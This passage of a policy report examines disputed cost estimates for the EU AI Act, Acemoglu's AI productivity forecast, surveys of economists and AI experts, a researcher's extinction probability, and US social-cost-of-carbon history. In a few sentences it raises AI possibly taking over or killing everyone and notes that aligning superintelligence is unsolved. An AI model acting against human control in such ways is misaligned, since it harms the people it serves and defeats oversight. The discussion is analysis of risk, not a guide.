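| Step | CDI | With CEPS's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI, 2021–2025 | About €182 billion | About €182 billion |
| Share that is high-risk | 100% | 10% |
| Cost of compliance | 17% | 17% at most |
| Total over five years | €31 billion | €3.1 billion at most |

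The total would be at most about €1.6 billion if the high-risk share were 5 percent, and €4.7 billion if it were 15 percent. Many developers already check that their systems are accurate without being legally required to, and economists usually exclude such costs from estimates of a law's cost because the law doesn't cause them. If companies already did half of the required work, the €3.1 billion would fall to about €1.6 billion.

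Like the CDI, DataGuidance dropped the restriction to high-risk systems. The headline of *EU*, its notice to compliance professionals about the study, gives the cost as 17 percent of "total AI investment costs".

Mueller defended his estimate in *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), published by the CDI's parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). He said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. He was right that this fraction was unknown; Renda and colleagues had written the same, adding that it would depend on the definition. But his €31 billion estimate requires every AI system to be high-risk. Mueller himself estimated that the sectors that the Act treated as high-risk made up about 35 percent of the economy by value. Even if all the AI in those sectors were high-risk, the total would be about €11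 billion. CEPS considered 35 percent far too high, because the Act covers specific uses within a sector and not the whole sector.

CEPS's total is also uncertain, because it depends on what counts as investment in AI. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* cites an OECD estimate of roughly €257 billion for the EU in 2023 alone, more than the CDI's implied total for five years. If 10 percent of that investment incurred a 17 percent cost, the total would be up to €4.4 billion for a single year. The CDI's method, which applies the 17 percent to all investment, would give €44 billion. The CDI's figure was about ten times too high for the investment it assumed, but the correction doesn't establish what the Act would cost.

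The CDI also got the timing wrong. It assigned the costs to the years up to 2025, but the Act entered into force only in August 2024, and its high-risk duties did not apply in any of those years.

### The €400,000 small business

The CDI's figure for small businesses is closer to the study's estimates. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new quality management system, meaning documented procedures for keeping products up to standard, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS suspected that the CDI had added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400. A company that already has such a system would pay much less.

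Mueller also claimed that the €400,000 cost would take about 40 percent of a small business's profits. He assumed annual turnover of €10 million, which at a 10 percent profit margin gives a profit of €1 million. But he compared a mostly one-off cost with a single year's profit. Over five years, the highest set-up cost plus maintenance comes to €687,000, or about 14 percent of the €5 million profit, which is still a serious expense for a small company.

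According to Tech Monitor, a Commission official called the €400,000 claim false and said the CDI had confused the Commission's impact assessment with a supporting study. The official was right about the confusion, but Tech Monitor's account attributes the supporting study to the European Investment Bank, and CEPS and its partners wrote it. Commission staff also said it would be "misleading" to include the cost of quality management systems, because most companies that make AI already had them. That reasoning applied less to new companies, and Renda and colleagues had warned that the cost might keep small companies out of the market.

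*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a short analysis of the dispute, discusses the CDI's report but mostly explains and criticises the Commission's own figures. That focus seems sensible, because a rival calculation had replaced the Commission's 10 percent assumption with 100 percent, and the assumption needed more scrutiny than that.

### How the figures spread

The press reported the €31 billion figure within a day. ITIF's *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021) reproduces a news report that converted the figure into dollars. In Romania, Economedia's *A new European law on artificial intelligence could cost the EU* gave the cost as $31 billion, changing the currency without converting the amount. Readers of these reports could not have seen either of the CDI's mistakes, because the reports did not include the calculation.

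In March 2022 Axel Voss (2022) repeated the claim about small businesses in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, which asked fellow members of the European Parliament to commission a substitute assessment. He used three of the CDI's figures without naming the CDI: 35 percent of the economy, €400,000 and 40 percent of profits. His version was stronger in two ways. Mueller had written "up to €400,000", while Voss wrote "at least €400,000". Voss also gave €10 million as the turnover of the average small or medium-sized European company, whereas Tech Monitor gives it as the CDI's limit for a small business.

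Voss also had better arguments, which didn't depend on the CDI's €31 billion estimate. He questioned the Commission's hourly wage of €32 for the people who would do the work, since AI developers earn far more. He also pointed out that the Commission had ignored second-order costs, such as companies deciding not to use AI.

Five years after the CDI's report, its figures were still in use. In March 2026, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) argued for postponing the Act's deadlines. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies. The €31 billion appears only in the headline, which she may not have written, but her article repeats the 40 percent of profits and the 20 percent fall in investment. It also gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate that complying with the Act would cost €3.3 billion a year. At that rate, five years would cost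 €16.5 billion, about half the headline figure.

Bonefeld-Dahl raised the initial cost for a company with 50 workers to between €320,000 and €600,000, plus as much as €150,000 a year after that. Her note on the €600,000 cites a German industry study that gives €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Half of her highest "initial" cost therefore seems to recur every year, and she may have counted some of it twice.

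### Whether it matters who paid

When the CDI's report appeared, The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to look up a think tank's board members before taking its reports at face value. This is reasonable advice because the people who pay for a study often choose its question and can decide not to publish an unwelcome answer. PwC used its research to advise clients on AI and said its 2017 report made a "compelling case" for investing in the technology. *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs, 2023), a presentation of Goldman Sachs's research, carries a notice that the bank does business with companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest.

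But looking up the CDI's board would not have revealed the mistake in its calculation. Finding it required knowing that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems. Judging studies by their backers would also count against CEPS, because the Commission paid for its study and wanted the law to pass. An assumption of 10 percent suited the Commission, just as 100 percent suited the law's opponents. A study's sponsorship is a reason to check its assumptions, particularly any that favour the sponsor, but the assumptions still have to be judged on their merits.

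| Estimate | Who paid or published | Method | Use by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | European Commission | Staff time for each requirement | Supported the Commission's impact assessment |
| Mueller, 2021 | CDI, a think tank | The study's 17% applied to all investment in AI | Voss repeated three of its figures |
| Frontier Economics, 2023 | UK government | Simulation of AI companies' revenues | Written as evidence for UK policy |
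| Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026 | DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association | Figures from several earlier studies | An appeal to EU lawmakers |

Regulators need cost estimates. Without one, the Commission could not have compared the burden on small and large companies or considered cheaper ways to enforce the law. An official who rejected every industry figure would also lose information that only companies have, such as how many hours it takes to document a system. Critics can use published estimates too, as Voss did when he quoted Renda and colleagues' admission that the high-risk share was unknown.

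Estimates of AI's benefits show less of this discipline. Implement Consulting Group's *The European AI innovation opportunity* (2025) estimates that Europe could gain €450 billion, with €200 billion from producing more AI and €250 billion a year from using it to invent things. As with PwC's figure, the word "opportunity" lets readers see the total without asking how likely Europe is to get it, or whether a particular law would change that.

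### Why the cost of regulation gets a number and catastrophe does not

Renda and colleagues examined the harm AI could do in the first part of their study. They found strong evidence that some uses can significantly affect all the fundamental rights recognised in EU law, and they described risks to safety from poor data and unclear liability. They described these harms in words but gave compliance costs in euros, so readers could not subtract one from the other to judge whether the law was worth its cost.

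They had practical reasons for this. An analyst can calculate the cost of keeping records by asking companies how many hours they expect to spend and multiplying by wages. But nobody can interview the people a law will save from being wrongly refused a loan, because nobody knows who they will be. For a catastrophe, there may be no past cases to study. Supporters of California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, had an especially difficult task. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) recounts that an official analysis described the bill's aim as preventing catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

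The CDI also left things out, but acknowledged only the missing costs. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) lists deterred investment, slower adoption of digital technology and the emigration of entrepreneurs as additional "unquantifiable costs", which implies that the true cost is higher than €31 billion. It doesn't list unquantifiable benefits, such as preventing discrimination or accidents. (Although ITIF called deterred investment unquantifiable, Mueller's press release had quantified it with the 20 percent figure.) A reader who treats the unquantified harms as zero commits the McNamara fallacy.

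The UK government commissioned an analysis that was meant to be broader. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) models four effects of regulation: banned products, compliance costs, changes in consumers' trust and changes in investors' uncertainty. Regulation can produce a benefit in this model because people who trust AI more will buy more of it and share more data. But the model measures the result mainly as a change in AI companies' revenues. If a rule prevented a fatal accident, the model would count the life saved only if it made customers more willing to buy AI. Frontier Economics warns that its results are "indications rather than projections".

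Scientists do not agree on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Druzin and colleagues argue that governments therefore have a duty to act under the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. This argument avoids inventing a probability, but the principle alone doesn't tell a government how much to spend or which rule to choose. An opponent with a figure in euros will seem to have the more exact case.

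A break-even calculation can narrow this gap without a forecast of disaster. At $10 million for a statistical life, a law that cost $36 billion would break even if it prevented 3,600 deaths over the five years, or 360 if it cost a tenth as much. Officials could then ask whether the law could plausibly prevent 360 deaths, which is easier than estimating how many people AI will kill. Because the calculation leaves out discrimination, surveillance and manipulation, which were among the main reasons for the AI Act, 360 is an upper limit on the deaths the law would need to prevent.

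### Citation and influence

The press repeated the €31 billion figure for a long time, but there is little evidence here that it changed a law. The strongest documented link is Voss's request, which put the CDI's other figures in front of the parliamentarians responsible for the Act. Frontier Economics also cited the request when explaining why a study for the UK government should look beyond compliance costs. There, the request contributed a criticism of the Commission's method. Frontier Economics gives its own reasons for accepting that criticism, and they do not depend on the €31 billion.

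The postponement of the high-risk duties is harder to interpret. Bonefeld-Dahl asked for it in March 2026, and in July the EU moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Her request may have influenced the decision, but the legislation was already under discussion when she wrote, and she was trying to affect its terms. Showing that the figures mattered would require evidence such as an amendment that cites them or a negotiator's account of changing position because of them.

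## Economists, AI researchers and the dispute over who can forecast AI's effects

Officials can rarely check a forecast about AI themselves, so they tend to judge it by the standing of the person who made it. Economists have a great deal of standing. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) describes a steeply hierarchical profession that has unusual access to government and pays little attention to neighbouring fields.

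From 2000 to 2009, 0.3 percent of the references in the *American Economic Review* were to the top 25 sociology journals and 0.8 percent were to the top 25 political science journals. References to economics were much more common in the leading sociology and political science journals, at 2.3 and 4.1 percent. In a 2006 survey of American professors, 57 percent of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 25 percent of sociologists. Only about 44 economists replied.

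Elite departments also dominate economics more than other social sciences. Between 2010 and 2014, people from the top five departments held 72 percent of the elected seats on the American Economic Association's council. The equivalent figure in sociology was 20 percent. Fourcade and colleagues point out that this concentration could reflect agreement about what good work is, control by a few departments, or both.

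Economists can give governments nearly unanimous advice, and many of them work in finance ministries, central banks and international organisations. Their models, like Jones's, often include a social planner, which makes it easy to turn a result into advice. None of this shows that economists are wrong about AI. Fourcade and colleagues did not report citations to computer science, and their data predate today's AI models.

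### Acemoglu's 0.7 percent

In April 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel Prize in economics later that year, released one of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic effects. His draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and it is the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth.

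Anyone can check the forecast, because it is a single multiplication. In the published version, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. It says that the gain to the whole economy equals the share of tasks affected, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The draft's figure comes from four inputs:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent.

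- **19.9 percent** is the share of work exposed to AI. It comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which raters judged whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could halve the time a task takes.
- **23 percent** is the share of exposed work that companies would find it profitable to automate. It comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, so Acemoglu had to assume that language models would follow the same pattern.
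- **27 percent** is the average saving in labour costs, which Acemoglu took from early experiments with workers who used AI.
- **57 percent** is labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks.

The first three of the four inputs describe AI at about its 2023 level, although Acemoglu's forecast covers the following decade. Eloundou and colleagues judged models like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The experiments used tools of the same age or older, and Svanberg and colleagues used the costs of the time. The fourth input has little to do with how good or cheap AI is. Acemoglu thought his estimate might even be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. He expected smaller savings on tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success.

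Later estimates of the same inputs are higher. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (September 2025) puts the exposed share of labour income at 40 percent. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks in which each year of progress in AI models cut task time by 8 percent. It uses Acemoglu's framework to estimate a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, 28 times his figure.

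Most of that difference comes from changes to the arithmetic, not from assuming better AI. The calculation leaves out the 23 percent for profitability. It also uses 175 percent, a projected rise in productivity, where Acemoglu uses a saving in labour costs, which can't exceed 100 percent. A 175 percent rise in productivity means workers do 2.75 times as much in an hour, which cuts the labour cost of each task by 64 percent. Using that figure reduces the 20 percent to 7 percent, and restoring the profitability input reduces it to 1.7 percent.

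The table shows how Acemoglu's result changes with these inputs. Every row after the first is a new calculation, and the larger results are rougher because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes.

| Change to the inputs | Work exposed | Worth automating | Saving in labour cost | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| More work exposed | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
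| Larger savings | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 1.7% |
| All exposed work worth automating | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| All three | 40% | 100% | 64% | 15% |

The gain in the last row roughly equals Goldman Sachs's extra 1.4 points a year added up over a decade. A reader who expects AI to keep improving could therefore use Acemoglu's formula to support a gain twenty times his 0.71 percent. The second decimal place in that figure is falsely precise.

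*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Scientific research is the obvious candidate. If AI sped up invention, productivity could grow faster for decades, and his formula would not show it whatever inputs he chose. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Acemoglu deliberately looked only ten years ahead and doubted longer forecasts of AI's effect on research. It also cites evidence that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, a trend that AI would have to overcome.

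His abstract states the main condition, that AI works by saving costs on individual tasks, so the 0.7 percent is a fairly clear conditional result. It is much weaker as a forecast, because AI might do more than save costs on existing tasks and the 2023 inputs are already out of date.

### The demand for a published model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, made a similar demand of people who warn about extinction. He argued in 2023 that they had no formal, published model that others could examine.

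Such models now exist, but they only partly answer Cowen. Jones published his in an economics journal in 2024, and Growiec and Prettner wrote an explicit formula for p(doom). Jones takes the danger as given and asks how a planner should respond, while Growiec and Prettner multiply probabilities that they call illustrations. Neither model explains step by step how an AI would come to kill everyone.

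Another reply is that a formal model would not supply the missing evidence. A few equations with invented inputs could satisfy Cowen without teaching anyone anything about the danger. Engineers and doctors also give warnings worth heeding without first publishing a model. Still, Cowen is right that a written model makes it easier to find the weak step in an argument. Critics of Acemoglu could say exactly which of his numbers they rejected, which is rarely possible with warnings about AI.

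Publication is also a poor test if journals turn away unusual work. In comments on LessWrong, Growiec writes that reviewers "hate unfamiliar setups", that editors prefer to play it safe, and that publishing papers on transformative AI is "a nightmare". He says that papers making small changes to established models are much easier to publish but are likely to be irrelevant or misleading.

Growiec shares a complaint common among AI researchers, that economists assume away the technology in question. He says his fellow economists typically take for granted that AI will always be a tool that people use. Standard growth models divide the inputs to production into capital and labour, so an AI that runs a company counts as capital, as a forklift does. Growiec instead divides them into physical work and information processing, which puts that AI in the same category as a human manager. He thinks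 Acemoglu's paper reflects economists' lack of interest in drastic change and probably did not cause it.

Jones got published using a planner and a utility function familiar to macroeconomists, which fits this account. But Growiec is describing his own experience and gives no rejection rates, and some reviewers may have had good reasons for rejecting papers. Growiec still considers peer review better than posting papers without it, and he proposes a new mainstream journal.

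### The same questions for economists and AI experts

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested whether economists expect modest growth only because they expect modest advances in AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

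The participants first said how they expected the American economy to grow. For 2025 to 2029, every group's median forecast for annual GDP growth was between 2.4 and 2.5 percent. For 2045 to 2049, economists expected 2.5 percent and AI experts 3.0 percent. Both groups expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2 percent a year by 2030, compared with 0.97 percent in 2025. That increase in the growth rate is about three times the one Acemoglu attributes to AI, although some of it could have other causes.

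The participants then had to assume rapid AI progress. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Annual GDP growth in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
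| AI experts | 62% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 59% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The results count against the claim that economists make low forecasts only because they underestimate the technology. The economists gave moderate or rapid progress almost the same probability as the AI experts did. Even when they had to assume that AI could outperform people at most tasks, their median forecast was 3.5 percent. The most common reason they gave for their low forecasts was that technologies such as electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. Someone who shares Growiec's view could answer that electricity and computers were tools, and that economists are still treating AI as one.

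Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within the groups than between them. The disagreement was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon such AI would arrive, which the economist Tom Cunningham had thought was the main issue.

The survey has limits as a comparison between professions. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it. Of the 52 AI experts, 25 worked in policy, so at most 27 build AI. For the combined distributions, they cut off growth forecasts at 10 percent, although some experts had gone well above that. A median also obscures a small group that expects explosive growth.

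The models of AI risk use higher growth rates than the respondents forecast. Jones assumes 10 percent growth, which is above even the AI experts' 90th percentile for the rapid scenario. At their median of 5.3 percent, with his yearly hazard of 1 percent, the planner with log utility would never switch the AI on, and the model would no longer produce the one-in-three figure. Growiec and Prettner's preferred case has growth of 30 percent, far above any group's median.

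Technologists' public statements can sound much more dramatic than the survey's medians. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, while the economists expected 6 percent in 2030, even with rapid AI progress. Amodei was describing a possible outcome and the economists were giving a middle estimate, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The economists also had to write down their reasons, and the survey took eight hours on average.

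### "More than 10 percent"

On September 9, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post that AI could kill everyone and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News quoted the post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger's colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned the day before and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

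Hubinger gave a minimum of "more than" 10 percent, which could mean 11 percent or 60 percent. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omitted "more than" and so presented the minimum as an estimate. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* kept the phrase and explained that this was Hubinger's personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from current models low. Hubinger's wording also leaves some doubt about whether he meant the chance that AI will kill everyone or the chance that it will be able to do so, though most readers will assume the first.

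A 10 percent chance over ten years equals a yearly hazard of about 1.05 percent, almost exactly the rate Jones used. The match is not evidence for either figure, because Jones made his up and Hubinger published no calculation. In Jones's model, with 10 percent growth and log utility, the planner gives up on AI once the ten-year risk exceeds about 15 percent. Readers therefore can't work out from "more than 10 percent" whether even this unusually bold planner would give up on AI.

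In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues that when the public hears "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title, they assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold adds that Hubinger left college only in 2019. He accepts that technical people can use such probabilities to compare and revise their beliefs. He also thinks they should warn the public about AI, but without "a made-up probability".

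Gold is right about what listeners assume, and Hubinger's word "personally" is easy to miss. But if Hubinger had followed Gold's solution and written only that AI poses serious risks, readers couldn't have told whether he meant one chance in ten or one in a million, which call for very different policies. The lack of evidence is an equally strong objection to the claim that the risk is negligible. Hubinger's age matters less than Gold suggests, because even a researcher with a longer career would have no past extinctions to study.

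A better warning would have included a range and what would change it. Hubinger did give one reason that other specialists can examine, and it is more informative than the percentage. He acknowledged that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is, to make it act as people intend.

### Whom institutions consult

The US Federal Reserve turned to both economists and the technology industry in 2026. Its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, set up five task forces to review the central bank's operations, including one that will assess how AI and other technologies affect productivity and jobs. According to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, Jones leads that task force with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Asha Sharma, who runs Microsoft's Xbox business.

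Jones is well qualified for the subject as a leading expert on economic growth. He was also on leave at Anthropic, and Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, so all three leaders have ties to businesses that could gain or lose from what the Federal Reserve concludes about AI.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has recruited economists, and in 2024 it made Aaron Chatterji of Duke University its chief economist. Economists inside these companies may see data on how people use AI that outsiders can't, which could improve their forecasts. An economist's reputation for independence also makes a company's research more persuasive, whether or not the research is any better.

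Fourcade and colleagues give some evidence that economists' employers influence their views. They cite an estimate that economists who publish on finance and industrial organisation earn 40 percent of their income from consulting. They also cite Luigi Zingales, who studied 150 widely downloaded papers on executive pay and found that those without a business-school author were significantly less likely to be positive about the level of pay. This is a correlation, and economists who already approved of high pay may have chosen to work in business schools. It is still a reason for the Federal Reserve to publish the assumptions behind anything the task force concludes.

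### What record each group can show

Neither economists nor AI researchers have a track record of forecasting the effects of advanced AI, because the effects that matter most have not happened yet. Their records on other questions are mixed. Fourcade and colleagues note that few economists foresaw the 2008 financial crisis, although it arose within their own subject. The crisis seems to have made governments and the press consult economists more.

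AI researchers know the technology better than economists do, but their forecasts of it have been unstable. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. The median date by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When respondents were asked about automating every occupation, their median date was 2116. Growiec thinks the later date is unreliable, and suspects that some respondents gave later dates to avoid admitting that AI might take over.

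Superforecasters have the best-documented forecasting record. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and a later study found they stayed accurate for several years. But the tournament was about geopolitics, and skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to predicting the economy of 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the 2026 survey, says that it will eventually be possible to see whose predictions were most accurate. The first results, for 2030, may reveal little about whether economists or AI experts forecast better, because the two groups gave almost the same medians for growth, productivity and the pace of AI progress. They differ most on growth in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly, and nobody will be able to score those forecasts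 if progress is slow.

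## The social cost of carbon: what governments did with a contested risk model

Climate policy has the longest official record of a government relying on economic models whose forecasts nobody can check for decades. Since 2008, US agencies writing regulations have put a dollar value on the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year, which economists call the social cost of carbon. Official values have ranged from about $1 to $190 a tonne, and in 2025 the White House told agencies to stop using the figure almost entirely.

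### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a dollar figure

The values come from integrated assessment models, which join a simple climate model to a simple economic model. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy), which the economist William Nordhaus first presented in 1990. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), which set the first government-wide values, describes how DICE works.

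DICE multiplies world GDP by the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output to get emissions. It then calculates how much of the gas stays in the air and how far temperatures rise. The second step depends on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. A damage function turns the warming, T, into lost income. The share of GDP that remains is

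L = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²).

Modellers usually choose π₁ and π₂ so that 2°C of warming costs 1 or 2 percent of GDP, and 3 or 4°C costs 2 to 4 percent. To find the social cost of carbon, they run the model with and without a small amount of extra carbon dioxide and add up the difference in consumption over the years.

Most of that damage lies far in the future, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than one today. A standard formula is

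R = δ + γg,

where δ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, g is growth in consumption per person, and γ is the same coefficient as in Jones's utility function. Nordhaus used 1.5 percent for δ and 2 for γ. The British economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for a δ of about zero, and set γ at 1. If growth is 2 percent, Nordhaus's rate is 5.5 percent and Stern's is 2 percent. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138 at Stern's.

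A higher γ makes the planner in Jones's model more cautious about AI. It has the opposite effect in most climate models, because future people in those models are richer and a dollar matters less to the rich.

### A value of zero, and a court's objection

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy standards for light trucks. For the final year, it tightened the standard until the next improvement would have cost as much as it was worth. It counted fuel savings and some effects on air pollution, crashes and noise. It gave no value to lower carbon emissions, on the grounds that published estimates of their value varied too widely.

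Eleven states, the District of Columbia, New York City and four public interest groups challenged the rule. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against NHTSA in November 2007 and issued a revised opinion, *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*, in August 2008. The judges wrote that the value of reducing emissions was "certainly not zero". When NHTSA argued that it had assigned no value, as opposed to a value of zero, they answered, "We fail to see the difference." Several commenters and a scientific committee whose work NHTSA used elsewhere in the rule had recommended a value of $50 per ton of carbon, or $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide. At that price, each gallon of gasoline saved would have been worth about 15 cents more.

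The ruling was fairly narrow. The court held that an agency that sets a standard by cost-benefit analysis can't count lost sales and jobs in the car industry while ignoring carbon. It didn't choose a figure or order every agency to calculate one.

In *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Metcalf and Stock (2017) recount that NHTSA first proposed $7 a tonne in 2008, in 2006 dollars. It averaged $14, an estimate of damage to the whole world, and zero, an estimate of damage to the United States, so the result measured neither. By October NHTSA had moved to $2 for the United States and $33 for the world. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started from the same collection of studies but selected from them differently, and got $40 or $68 for the world, depending on the discount rate.

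### How the official figure changed

The White House convened the working group in 2009 to end this confusion. The group ran DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND, with five scenarios for growth and emissions and 10,000 values of climate sensitivity per scenario. That made 150,000 runs for each discount rate. The average at a 3 percent rate was $21. The group also published averages of $5 and $35 for rates of 5 and 2.5 percent, and a fourth figure, $65, for unusually bad outcomes.

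A committee of the National Research Council had concluded the year before that the value could be anywhere from $1 to $100, and that "only order-of-magnitude estimates appear warranted". The working group reported its results to the nearest ten cents. But it avoided the worst of what Manski calls incredible certitude, because it gave four values, described them as provisional and urged agencies to consider the full range.

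Published figures are hard to compare because they use dollars of different years and because a tonne emitted later does more damage. The third column below converts them to 2020 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Official value | As published | 2020 emissions, 2020 dollars | Discount rate | Whose damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2010 | $21 (2010 emissions, 2007 dollars) | About $32 | 3% | The world's |
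| Working group, 2016 | $42 (2020 emissions, 2007 dollars) | $51 | 3% | The world's |
| First Trump administration | $1 to $7 | About the same | 7% and 3% | The United States' |
| Interim value, 2021 | $51 | $51 | 3% | The world's |
| EPA, 2023 | $190 | $190 | 2% | The world's |

The rise from $32 to $51 came from updates to the three models, including new damage functions and a separate treatment of sea level rise in DICE and PAGE. The discount rate and the scope stayed the same.

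The fall to between $1 and $7, the range usually quoted for the first Trump administration, came from two changes in method rather than from new science. Counting only damage inside the United States cut the figure from about $51 to $7, and raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent cut it to $1. The domestic count had some justification, since White House guidance required agencies to analyse major rules from a domestic perspective, and Americans pay much of the cost of American rules. But the working group had argued in 2010 that no country can solve the problem alone, and that the United States was asking others to act too. The working group also put the domestic share at 7 to 23 percent of world damage, a range it called "highly speculative".

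EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) raised the value to $190. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Is About to Get Much More Expensive*, a legal commentary on the draft, attributed the increase largely to a lower discount rate and better science. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. At a rate of 2.5 percent, the old models gave about $76 in 2020 dollars and EPA's new ones gave $120. New modelling therefore multiplied the value by about 1.6, and lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent multiplied it by about 2.4. The choice of rate depends partly on evidence, such as the research Metcalf and Stock cite suggesting that investors use low rates for the very distant future, and partly on a judgement about what the living owe to people not yet born.

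### Pindyck's charge

The abstract of *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (Pindyck, 2013) answers the title's question with "Very little." Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the models create an illusion of precision and that a modeller can get almost any result by choosing the inputs.

Robert Pindyck mainly criticized the damage function, which he called "completely made up". No economic theory implies the formula in DICE, and nobody has observed an economy for decades after 5°C of warming. Nordhaus had supported his choice with a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a loss of 1 to 5 percent of GDP at 4°C. But the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of several models like DICE.

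A small change to the formula can roughly double the estimated loss at high temperatures. Suppose that π₁ is zero and that 3°C of warming costs 2 percent of GDP. At 7°C the formula gives a loss of 10 percent. If the temperature is cubed instead of squared, with the same loss at 3°C, the loss at 7°C is 21 percent. (These figures were calculated for this report, but Pindyck suggests the same comparison.) Studies of moderate warming can't show which version is right.

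Climate sensitivity is uncertain too, though physics gives modellers a better basis for estimating it. In a simple model, warming is proportional to 1/(1 − f), where f measures how strongly initial warming causes further warming. If f is 0.8 instead of 0.6, the eventual warming doubles.

In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (working paper 2015, journal version 2017), Pindyck objected to handling uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with random inputs, because nobody knows which probabilities to give the inputs. He had tried three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming. The working group's 150,000 runs have a similar limitation. The group varied climate sensitivity but kept the damage function fixed in DICE, so a third of the runs don't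 test the input that Pindyck trusted least.

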